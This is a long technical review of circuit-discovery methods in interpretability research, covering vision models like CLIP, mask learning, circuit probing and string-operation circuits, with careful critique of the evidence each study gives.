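The choice of the 25 images for each concept also matters. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of top-scoring neurons in image classifiers can change when researchers swap a few of the example images. They include CLA among the methods that build such circuits, although they tested simpler scoring rules. To make circuits more stable, they repeat the search 1,000 times, deleting images at random each time, and keep only the neurons that almost always reappear. In the circuit for digital watches, this removed neurons that respond mainly to hands and wrists. On ImageNet, with everything else zeroed,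 the remaining circuits recognised their own class better than the original ones (95% against 83%) and needed about half as many neurons.

CatFish has the same weakness. The plain background separates the two patches, but each patch is a complete photo with its own surroundings. For tench, CLA might have found a circuit for fishermen's fingers instead of fish. If most tench photos show hands, pruning a finger circuit would lower accuracy on the tench classes, leave most other classes unaffected, and spread the probability of tench-hotpot images over the hotpot classes, just as pruning a fish circuit would. Kwon and colleagues criticise CLA for merging everything into one circuit tied to a class, whereas their own method finds several circuits for a single image. For one photo of a scoreboard, it found 17, including separate circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

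## Shape, colour and text: later tests and edits in vision models

Rajaram and colleagues also tested their method on CLIP, which had no CatFish-like training to give it separate concepts. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with several captions and choosing the best match. It also responds to writing in the picture, so it may classify an apple as an iPod if somebody tapes an "iPod" label to it. The researchers set out to find the part of CLIP that detects text and switch it off.

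### A text circuit in CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues used 50 images to find a circuit for telling red traffic lights from green ones, and 100 to test it. Some images showed real traffic lights. Others were ordinary ImageNet photos with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written across them in random sizes, colours and positions. Misleading images, held out for testing, showed a real light with the name of the opposite colour written over it.

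CLIP classified 3% of the misleading images correctly. The researchers used Cross-Layer Attribution to find a text circuit and circuit pruning to remove it. They tried three of CLIP's layers and a range of circuit sizes. In layer 3, pruning 6% of the edges raised accuracy to 87%.

Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. CLIP did far worse because the text gave the wrong answer and CLIP nearly always followed it. Any damage that stopped CLIP from using the text could have raised accuracy to about 50%, even if it also destroyed all information about the light. To reach 87%, CLIP must still have detected the light's colour. The light therefore served as a control within the same image, like the loafer in sportscar-loafer.

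The edit doesn't show that the circuit detects text in general. CatFish's classes are defined by pairs of objects, but the researchers were guessing that CLIP has one detector for real traffic lights and another for writing. All the writing in their images named a traffic light, so the circuit might respond only to words like "red" and "green", or it might respond to any sharp marks pasted onto a photo. Testing the same edit on the iPod label and on meaningless scribbles would help to separate these possibilities. Rajaram and colleagues did not report accuracy on images without text after the edit, or a comparison with pruning random channels.

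*Seeing Through Circuits* describes a later experiment that included both checks. It used a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. For each of 13 words, such as "orange" and "church", the researchers searched for a circuit by removing edges one at a time, as ACDC does, using pairs of photos that differed only in whether the word was written on them.

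They then weakened the circuit by steering, which shifts activations along a chosen direction. For each component that sends information along the circuit's edges, they used the average difference between its activations with and without the text as the direction. On new images, they subtracted the part of each component's activation that lay along its direction.

With a large word on the photo, OpenCLIP gave that word as its answer 39.1% of the time, and steering reduced this to 2.8%. The researchers had chosen the steering strength to cut the attack's success by about 90%, so the effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8% on photos without text and rose from 34.7% to 50.0% on photos with text. Steering against text along the border of the image reduced accuracy on clean photos more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit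 didn't reduce the attack's success until the model's performance was deteriorating heavily.

Some evidence also suggests that CLIP processes writing along a separate route. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced how OpenCLIP connects icons to abstract words, such as a flame and a face to "angry". When the word was written on the icon, many of the paths led from simple visual features to features associated with text, and formed a distinct cluster. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The feature labels came from another AI model's descriptions of the icons, so they are less certain than those in CatFish.

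### Colour and shape in image generators

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) used images with exactly known factors to study why some image generators can combine familiar attributes in new ways and others can't. Their simplest dataset, Shapes2D, contains circles and triangles that are red or blue and large or small. They trained generators on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one factor. The hardest new combination was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two factors.

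One generator was MaskGIT, which represents an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed list and learns to fill in hidden tokens. The researchers judged its images with probes, small classifiers that identify shape, colour and size. MaskGIT got all three factors right in 85.6% of its images for familiar combinations but only 0.7% for the small blue triangle.

They also trained a version with an additional objective based on JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which required the model to predict its own internal activations for some parts of the image from those for other parts. This objective rewards gradual improvement, because a predicted activation can be closer to or further from the target, whereas a token is either right or wrong. The new version was better at producing unfamiliar combinations.

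To find a circuit for each combination, Farid and colleagues set MLP neurons to zero and kept the 10% with the largest effect on the combination's score. They then compared the circuits of combinations that differed in only one factor. A large red sphere and a large blue sphere have the same shape and size, so differences between their circuits should identify neurons that deal with colour. Comparing a cube with a sphere of the same colour and size does the same for shape.

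Finally, they zeroed the neurons for one factor and measured how far probe accuracy fell on new combinations that differed from the training examples in two factors. The table gives the falls in percentage points:

| Model | Combinations | Colour neurons ablated | Shape neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT with JEPA | varying in colour | 38 | 6 |
| MaskGIT with JEPA | varying in shape | 5 | 41 |
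| Standard MaskGIT | varying in colour | 18 | 14 |
| Standard MaskGIT | varying in shape | 15 | 17 |

In the JEPA version, ablating the colour neurons mainly damaged colour, and ablating the shape neurons mainly damaged shape. In standard MaskGIT, ablating either set damaged both factors by similar amounts.

Two models trained on the same structured data can therefore differ in whether a factor has its own circuit. The method found separate parts in the JEPA version, so its failure to find them in standard MaskGIT more likely reflects the network than a flaw in the method. Two other measurements support this explanation: in the JEPA version, fewer attention heads affected several factors at once, and circuits for different combinations shared fewer neurons.

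Farid and colleagues report how far accuracy fell, but not the starting accuracies. (The test can't have used Shapes2D's small blue triangle, on which standard MaskGIT's accuracy was only 0.7%, too low for the reported falls.) Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a low starting point could hide some of the damage to the targeted factor and make the two falls look more alike than they should. But a low starting point can't explain why ablating the shape neurons lowered standard MaskGIT's accuracy by 14 points on combinations varying in colour, compared with 6 in the JEPA version.

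The results also don't show that separate circuits make the JEPA version generalise better, because the additional objective could have produced both effects independently. Farid and colleagues suspect that gradual objectives make it easier for a network to keep factors apart, but they say that current tools can't confirm this. They did not ablate neurons for size.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

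*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a similar comparison between circuits to remove the influence of image backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background instead of the bird. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's final activations recognised 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land.

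Their circuits consisted of features from a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, which single neurons often fail to do.

Chen and colleagues found one circuit on images with water backgrounds and another on images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits help identify the bird, while features in only one belong to the background. They then replaced the background features with their average values.

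If this assumption is right, the classifier should recognise more waterbirds on land and nearly as many landbirds on land as before. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features instead lowered accuracy to 22% for waterbirds on land and raised it to 100% for landbirds on land. The benefit therefore depended on which features were ablated.

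The assumption is still doubtful, because the training images mix the two concepts. Webbed feet, for example, appear mostly in images with water, so a feature for them might be only in the water circuit, and the edit would remove it as background. Alternatively, the edit might simply have made the classifier more inclined to answer "waterbird", which could raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without removing the background. Testing the classifier on landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations. Removing the background should improve accuracy on these images, while a general preference for "waterbird" should reduce it.

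*Seeing Through Circuits* gives another example of an edit with a predicted effect. The researchers found circuits that OpenCLIP uses to recognise assault rifles, revolvers and rifles, then tested them on a different task, matching ordinary photos with captions. Some of the captions had been altered by inserting words for dangerous objects. If the circuits carry information about weapons, suppressing them should make the model less likely to match those captions with the photos.

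Before steering, OpenCLIP wrongly retrieved tampered captions 11.7% of the time. Steering the weapon circuits reduced this to between 4.9% and 5.7%, while steering random edges reduced it to about 9%. Steering any set of edges would therefore have produced roughly 40% of the improvement. The remaining 60% is evidence that the circuits carry something more specific to weapons. The edit did not make ordinary matching worse overall, since the correct caption came first for 40.4% of photos before steering and for 42.0% to 43.5% afterwards.

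### Naming the concepts afterwards

All these experiments start with a concept and look for its circuit. Kwon and colleagues' Granular Concept Circuits method instead finds the circuits for an image first, and people then decide what each one represents.

The search starts from neurons whose activation on the image is among the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. It connects a neuron to one in the next layer if setting the first to zero greatly reduces the activation of the second, and if the two share an above-average number of the images that activate them most. The search continues through later layers until no more neurons qualify.

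Kwon and colleagues ablated all the circuits found for each of 100 ImageNet images. In ResNet-50, this lowered the average logit from 17.2 to 6.4. Ablating the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1, and ablating random neurons to 15.7. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter to the network. But the test removed all of an image's circuits together, so it can't show that the one named "sky" carries information about the sky. Researchers would have to ablate that circuit alone and compare images with and without sky.

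The evidence for the names comes mainly from human judgments. In a study with 33 participants, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and more than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because it connects only neurons that respond to many of the same images. People who look at those images are likely to see a common theme whether or not the network uses it.

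One example comes closer to testing a named concept. ResNet-50 had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit whose images resembled soccer balls raised the logit for schipperke, and so did doubling the activations of a circuit whose images resembled the dog. Both effects fit the concepts the circuits were named for, but a single image is little evidence for the method.

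### Joining the circuits of two classes

CatFish compared the circuit for tabby-pajama with the union of the circuits for tabby and pajama, but did not run that union by itself. *Seeing Through Circuits* did run unions, but they combined circuits for whole classes rather than for concepts within a class.

They used ten ImageNet classes, including tench, church and parachute. For each class they searched for a circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 photos. To test a circuit, they left its edges unchanged and replaced the values on all other edges with those from the same photo with the object painted out. They kept only circuits that still correctly classified more than 80% of the photos in their own class.

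This first test uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a church circuit could pass by outputting "church" for every image. The researchers then formed eight unions of circuits for every pair of classes and used them as two-way classifiers, without further training. Two circuits that always output their own class would be useless for this task, because their union has to distinguish between the two classes, such as churches and parachutes.

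They report that the unions can classify images in this way, and conclude that the model has separable mechanisms for the classes. Their direct search for circuits that distinguish two classes, repeated eight times per pair, makes this conclusion less certain. Most of the edges it found had appeared in the circuits of both classes, and far fewer in only one. Much of each union may therefore be shared mechanisms for recognising objects, with only a small part specific to churches or parachutes.

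The count probably overstates how many edges the two classes share, because the researchers assigned an edge to a class if it appeared in any search for that class. Repeated searches for the same class gave somewhat different circuits, with an IoU of about 0.6 to 0.8. Combining more searches therefore made an edge more likely to appear at least once for both classes.

The task also differs from CatFish in what the network has to combine. A circuit for the union of church and parachute has to recognise either object when it appears alone, while a tabby-pajama circuit has to use evidence about two objects in the same image. Success on the first task doesn't show how a network would do the second.

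### A circuit that is necessary but not sufficient

Ding and colleagues tested whether their icon circuits were both necessary and sufficient. To find the circuits, they had trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of OpenCLIP and traced the contributions of the transcoders' features backwards from the score for the correct word. The average circuit contained 162 features.

In the necessity test, they added random noise to the features on the paths that contributed most. At the highest noise level, the log probability of the correct word fell by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. A fall of 2 makes the word about seven times less probable. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit changed the log probability by less than 0.006.

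To test sufficiency, they kept the circuit and ablated every other feature with noise. The score was no better than with a random set of the same size, and close to its level when everything was ablated. They then restored the features outside the circuit, starting with the most active. With 3% restored, the score recovered to 50% of its original value, and with 4% it reached 98%. When they kept a random set in place of the circuit, even restoring all the outside features did not recover the score.

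The circuit was therefore necessary but not sufficient. It may have been insufficient because the tracing, like Cross-Layer Attribution, followed only positive contributions and so left out features that help by suppressing something else.

Ding and colleagues describe the additional features as a small complement to the circuit, but there may be many of them. If the 4% refers to all features outside the circuit, it amounts to about 23,600 of the transcoders' 589,824 features, or 145 times as many as the circuit contains. Only about 5% of all features are active on a typical icon, so the researchers would have had to restore roughly four-fifths of the active ones before the model worked almost normally.

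Using noise also makes the evidence for necessity harder to interpret. Noise, like zero ablation, can disrupt later layers, which may be part of why the score failed to recover when the 162 features were noisy. Replacing those features with their average values would show how much of the failure came from losing the information they carried.

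## Tasks made of two rules: does the network have a part for each?

The tabby and the pajamas in a CatFish image occupy different patches, but two rules can also concern the same objects, such as whether one shape lies inside another and whether the two touch. A network could learn to recognise the combination without working out either fact separately. To look for separate parts in networks trained on such tasks, researchers have mostly learned masks instead of computing attribution scores.

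### Learning a mask

The masks in these experiments give each weight or neuron a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop), and training changes only the masks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used such masks to find the weights responsible for one part of a task. They allowed only zeros and ones because values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

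Gradient descent works in small steps, and there is no small step from 0 to 1. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each weight a probability of being kept, drew random masks during training and adjusted the probabilities. The drawback of sampling is that the output can change a lot from one pass to the next. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, avoided it by multiplying each weight by

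m = σ(βs)

where s is an adjustable number for that weight, β is a number that rises during training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At β = 1, a weight with s = 0.1 gets a multiplier of 0.52, and one with s = −0.1 gets 0.48, so training can still easily change its mind about either. At β = 200, the same two values of s give almost exactly 1 and 0. The final mask keeps every weight whose s is positive.

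Training minimises

task loss + λ · (sum of all m)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds a small amount, λ, to the loss for each weight kept. In the experiments on two-rule tasks, λ was 10⁻⁸. Keeping all 27.9 million weights of the largest mask on one image network therefore added about 0.28 to the loss, while guessing among four possible answers gives a task loss of 1.39. The penalty is large enough for training to drop weights that contribute nothing, but too small to make it give up the task to save weights.

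Attribution scores each component with the rest of the network intact and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Mask learning treats the choice as an optimisation problem, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) puts it, so it can select components by how well they work together. If either of two neurons, A or B, is enough to detect contact, an accurate score for each would be zero, and a ranking would drop both. A mask can't drop both without failing the task, so it keeps one. But the penalty discourages keeping the other, so ablating the resulting circuit would leave the spare neuron to detect contact.

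Attribution also requires an existing output or neuron whose change researchers can measure. They can train a mask with only labelled examples, even for a rule whose result the network never had to output separately.

### Inside and in contact

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on puzzles made of four images. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this combined rule. It does this by turning each image into a vector and choosing the image whose vector is least similar to the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two other tasks combined "inside" or "contact" with a rule about the number of shapes.

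They then froze the network and learned a mask for one rule at a time. In the training puzzles for the "inside" mask, three images show one shape inside another and the fourth doesn't, whether or not the shapes touch. The masked network can solve these puzzles only if it detects "inside" and ignores contact.

For the final test, they returned to images like those in the original task. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the results should look like this:

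| What the puzzle tests | Three images | Odd image | "Inside" subnetwork alone | Network without that subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | inside, touching | not inside, touching | succeeds | fails |
| Contact | inside, touching | inside, not touching | fails | succeeds |

If the network instead recognises the combination as a single template, the subnetwork should do equally well on both kinds of puzzle, and the network without the subnetwork should also do equally well on both.

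The ablation test in the last column is better evidence than the test of the subnetwork alone, because mask training directly rewards success by the subnetwork, and its loss does not cover the weights left behind. But the ablation test is not fully independent of how the researchers chose the mask. For each rule in each network, they tried 24 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the layer at which masking starts. Among the combinations whose subnetwork had learned its rule, they picked the one with the largest ablation effect on validation puzzles. This favours masks that make the network look as if it has separate parts.

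### Results by architecture and pretraining

Lepori and colleagues experimented on two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and a small language model, BERT-Small. They also tried vision transformers, but these never learned the tasks well enough to test. They trained three networks per task and learned three masks per rule in each network.

The puzzles for BERT-Small used sentences. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the odd one out broke the pattern, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people". The two rules concerned the subject and the verb. Another task applied the same design to pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

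The table counts the rules, in each task, for which the difference between the two kinds of puzzle was statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Network | Rules tested | Subnetwork alone | After ablating the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The subnetworks always favored their own rule, as expected from their training. The ablation test succeeded in only half of the cases.

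As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights. The ablation results for trained and random networks differed significantly for all four BERT-Small rules but for only three of the six ResNet50 rules. Neither rule of the inside-and-contact task, the paper's main illustration, showed a significant difference in ResNet50.

ResNet50 gave a mixed result on the contact and number task. Ablating the contact subnetwork mainly damaged contact, but ablating the number subnetwork did not damage number in particular. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handles contact in a small, separate part and number more diffusely. The mask sizes complicate this explanation, because in two of the three networks the contact masks kept 6 to 8 million weights, while the number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million (although they also started at an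 earlier layer). The number result looks more like the example of neurons A and B, in that a small set of weights is enough to compare the numbers of shapes, but the remaining weights can do it too.

The researchers measured overlap in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". In each layer, three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96, so repeated searches found nearly the same weights. Three masks for "number" had an IoU of only 0.13 to 0.52. The researchers also compared the weights shared by all three "inside" masks with those shared by all three "number" masks, and the IoU was 0.03 to 0.32. This low overlap is consistent with the network having a separate part for each rule, but it is partly due to the sizes of the two sets. The "number" masks shared far fewer weights than the "inside" masks did, so the IoU would have been low even if one set had contained the other. When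 sets differ in size like this, Csordás and colleagues suggest dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set instead of the size of the union.

Pretraining made a clear difference only for language. When BERT-Small started from weights already trained on ordinary text, the ablation test gave the expected result more reliably, and the results depended less on the random seed. Some subnetworks were also much smaller. Those for the singular-verb rule shrank from 1–3.4 million weights to 17,000–65,000. ResNet50 showed no obvious benefit, but it was pretrained only on images from the puzzles, with a method that learns to match altered copies of the same image. The difference could therefore be due to language versus vision or to broad versus narrow pretraining.

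### Separate parts for the same rule

A network can also develop separate parts for reasons that have little to do with the rules. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d (keeping the last two digits of each sum), with separate input and output units for each pair. The networks learned addition separately for each pair, although an efficient network would learn it once and use it for both. To test this, the researchers trained a mask to find the weights needed for the first pair, then removed those weights. A feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on the first pair but stayed at 94% on the second. An LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps, scored 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

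When a network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, it shared more weights between the operations in its first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network computes. In the BERT-Small task, both rules depend on whether a word is singular or plural, but each applies to a different word, so the model's separate subnetworks may partly reflect the separate words. This explanation is less likely for the image tasks, because both rules apply to the same shapes.

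Csordás and colleagues also found weights that served particular combinations. They used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained a network on every kind of command, then learned a mask on a subset that included "jump" by itself but never in combination with other words. The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations. Other commands in the subset still required "twice", so if the network had one reusable part for "twice", the mask should have kept it. They did not look for such a part directly, whereas later researchers learned masks for individual string operations.

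### Two routes to the same answer

In the puzzles, the rules defined the task. Some tasks can be computed using either of two sets of intermediate variables, and the training data can't determine which set a network will use. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute (a² − b²) mod 113, the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. A network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply their sum by their difference, because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). For a = 5 and b = 3, the first route gives 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gives 8 × 2 = 16.

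Circuit probing learns a mask over the neurons in a single attention or MLP block. Its loss depends only on the vectors the block produces, not on the network's answers. The loss is low when inputs with the same value of the proposed variable give similar vectors and inputs with different values give different ones. If the variable is a² mod 113, for example, a = 4 and a = 109 should give similar vectors, because both squares leave a remainder of 16. To test the mask, the researchers take one example vector for each value and label new vectors by the nearest example. They also ablate the circuit and measure how well the network still does its task.

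They compared the results with several other methods. Linear and nonlinear probes read the variable from the network's activations. Amnesic probing erases whatever a linear probe could read and checks whether the network still works. Causal abstraction analysis changes the variable to a value from another input and checks whether the network gives the corresponding new answer. These were the results for the attention block:

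| Measurement | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing: variable read correctly | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear probe: variable read correctly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe: variable read correctly | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Task accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Task accuracy after amnesic probing | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
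| Causal abstraction: predicted new answer | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

All of these methods favour squaring and subtracting. Ablating the circuits for a + b and a − b did no harm because those circuits were empty. No choice of neurons grouped the vectors correctly, so the sparsity penalty removed every neuron.

The collapse after ablating either circuit is weak evidence by itself, because each circuit contained over half of the parameters (53.3% for a² and 53.5% for −b²). The two circuits must therefore also overlap. Causal abstraction is a more demanding test because it requires a particular new answer, which random damage would almost never produce. For example, if the network is computing 5² − 3² and the method replaces 5² with 7², the answer should change from 16 to 40.

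In a further experiment that used only the network's behaviour, Lepori and colleagues continued training it on a² alone and, separately, on a + b. It learned a² faster than a new network did and a + b more slowly, as one would expect if it already computed squares. The only method that gave no useful result was counterfactual embeddings, which alters activations until a probe reads a different value. The altered activations almost never produced the predicted answer for any of the four variables.

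### A variable shared by two tasks

Another experiment tested whether a network computes a variable once and uses it for two tasks. The input contained three numbers, a, b and c, and a marker indicating which task to perform. Task 1 depended on a mod 29 and b mod 31, while task 2 depended on a mod 29 and c mod 23. If the network has one part for a mod 29, ablating that part should break both tasks. Ablating the part for b mod 31 should break only task 1.

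| Ablated circuit | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a mod 29, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b mod 31, needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c mod 23, needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The pattern is as predicted, but the parts are far from cleanly separate. Assuming the intact network was nearly perfect, the task that didn't need the ablated variable still lost at least half its accuracy. The researchers also restricted the ablation to the part of the attention block where the circuits for b mod 31 and c mod 23 were mostly distinct. The two circuits overlapped almost completely in the block's other weights, which produce its final output.

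Even so, the comparison distinguishes the shared variable from the others, which amnesic probing, a cruder intervention, could not do. Amnesic probing reduced accuracy on both tasks to between 2.2% and 4.5% whichever variable it erased. Unlike in the networks that learned addition twice, the two tasks here share a circuit. Both read *a* from the same place in the input, which fits Csordás and colleagues' view that the location of the inputs strongly affects what a network shares.

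### Information that a network contains but does not use

On task 1, the answer doesn't depend on c. Circuit probing and linear probes accordingly failed to read c mod 23, but a nonlinear probe read it reliably, probably because the activations still identified c itself. A probe that can tell that c is 50 can learn that 50 mod 23 is 4, and with only 113 possible values of c, a flexible classifier can learn the remainder for each one. The nonlinear probe's success therefore shows only that c mod 23 can be computed from the activations, and the network itself may not have computed it.

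Linear probes can be wrong in the same way. Lepori and colleagues trained a network on (a² + b) mod 113, a task that requires a² but not b². Both linear and nonlinear probes read b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, close to the 50% expected if the activations identify only b. (Most squares mod 113 come from two values of b, such as 4 and 109. The example vector for each square comes from one of them, so the test gets that value right and the other wrong.) Causal abstraction analysis also found that the network did not use b².

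Linear probes and circuit probing also gave different results during training. This network first memorised its training examples and learned to answer new ones much later, with near-perfect accuracy by about epoch 17,500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Linear probes could read a² almost from the beginning, while circuit probing improved gradually, passing 90% before epoch 10,000. The linear probes therefore succeeded early because of information about a, whereas circuit probing tracked the development of a part that computes a².

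To show that a network uses a variable, researchers need evidence first that a circuit computes it, and then that ablating the circuit harms performance. Ablating the circuit that circuit probing returned for b² destroyed the network's performance, even though the network never used b². Lepori and colleagues argue that the circuit had failed to compute b², so nobody could predict what removing it would do.

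### Can a mask create the circuit it finds?

Choosing which weights to keep is a way of programming a network. Suppose four connections with weights 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 carry the same signal to a neuron. Together they multiply the signal by 0.3, but keeping only the connections with weights 0.3 and 0.5 multiplies it by 0.8.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights and learned which weights to keep, without changing their values. The resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photos as well as a trained ResNet-34. Their explanation is that a large network has so many subnetworks that some will do well at almost any task. Finding a mask that computes "inside" therefore doesn't prove that the original network computed it.

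*Break It Down* confirms the problem in random networks, where masks found subnetworks that did better on their own rule than on the other. The paper answers it with ablation results. In random ResNet50s, ablating a subnetwork left performance at chance on both kinds of puzzle. In random BERT-Small models, it often left the network better at the rule whose subnetwork had been removed than at the other rule, the reverse of the expected pattern.

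This control has two weaknesses. A random ResNet50 probably had little ability to lose, so ablation was unlikely to show a difference. The researchers also reused the settings they had chosen for the trained networks instead of picking the best of 24 for the random ones. A stronger test would be to learn a mask for an irrelevant rule in a *trained* network, such as "number" in a network trained on "inside" and "contact". In another experiment, the researchers first pruned ResNet50s to the weights needed for "contact" and "number", then repeated the analysis. The results hardly changed, which makes it somewhat less likely that learning the masks had created circuits from weights the networks did not use.

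Circuit probing includes the stronger kind of test. The failed search for b² and the empty circuits for a + b and a − b show that the method can find nothing in a trained network. It also has less freedom to build something new, because it selects from a few hundred neurons in one block instead of millions of weights. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), whose method reappears in benchmarks on compiled transformers, measures this freedom by counting the bits needed to describe a mask. By its standard, a good probe should score high on a trained model and low on one whose weights have been reset.

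Lepori and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and found the clearest effect in the attention block of layer 6. Ablating this circuit made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with more distracting nouns than the ones used to find the circuit. To control for general damage, they also ablated random sets of the same number of neurons from the rest of the block, which did not have this effect. With the same search, they found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, possibly because several blocks do the same job. They accept that circuit probing can't prove that a real model lacks a computation.

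Even a mask that passes both tests in a trained model may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned masks over GPT-2's edges for the task of supplying "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1%, compared with about 2% for random sets of those sizes. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. Without either circuit, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names.

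They conclude that both circuits are real and that the model has many mechanisms for the same task. The ablation result makes this less certain, because the model fails when the first circuit is removed, even though more than 1,190 of the second circuit's edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or edges outside the second circuit interfere with it, so that it works only when the mask silences them.

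These masks were also trained to produce the failure after ablation. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that the underlying method, DiscoGP, has a loss term that pushes the rest of the network towards random answers. Passing a necessity test is much weaker evidence when the search has already optimised for it.

A stricter training target can reduce this freedom. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared two versions of another mask method, Edge Pruning. When the mask was trained only to favour the right name, the least similar pair of circuits from repeated runs had an IoU of 0.064. When it was trained to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest IoU was 0.34. *Break It Down* used a looser target than either, because it trained its masks to solve a new puzzle without having to match the original network's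 answers.

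## String operations and sequence arithmetic: combining and editing circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained each mask to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, the stricter kind of target. Their tasks were ten string operations from the PCFG SET dataset. Some of these are related in known ways. For example, repeating a string is the same as copying it twice. They could therefore check whether the circuits are related in the same way, and what happens when two circuits are joined.

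| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| remove first | A B, C D | C D |
| remove second | A B, C D | A B |

### One mask per operation

Mondorf and colleagues trained a single transformer with about 58 million parameters on all ten operations and on nested commands such as "reverse repeat A B C". Its encoder reads the command and the string, and its decoder writes the answer one symbol at a time. The model answered at least 94% of commands correctly for each of the six single-string operations and at least 83% for each of the four two-string operations.

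They then froze the model and used continuous sparsification to learn a mask for each operation. They had first checked on small compiled transformers that this method recovers the right neurons. The masks keep or drop neuron activations, not weights. They set each dropped neuron to its average value over examples of that operation.

The smallest circuit, for copy, kept 13% of the neurons, and the largest, for prepend, kept 39%. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's probabilities for each output symbol match the full model's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Every circuit scored at least 0.90 on its own operation.

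Circuit sizes depend partly on the sparsity penalty. When the researchers made the penalty for the repeat operation a hundred times smaller, the circuit grew from 20% of the neurons to 65%, while its faithfulness rose only from 0.95 to 0.99.

In the decoder, the copy circuit consists mostly of neurons in cross-attention, the part that brings in information from the encoder. Mondorf and colleagues point out that copying should need mostly cross-attention. But the circuits for the other five single-string operations have much the same layout, so the layout is weak evidence that the mask found anything specific to copying.

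### Scoring only the symbols that differ

To see how specific the circuits were, the researchers gave each one the commands for other operations. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, so it may be able to partly perform that operation.

A swapped string is mostly the same as a copied one. Swapping the first and last symbols of A B C D E gives E B C D A, so a circuit that only copies will still be right about the three middle symbols and about where to stop. If it agrees perfectly with the model at those four positions and not at all at the other two, its faithfulness is 4/6, or 0.67.

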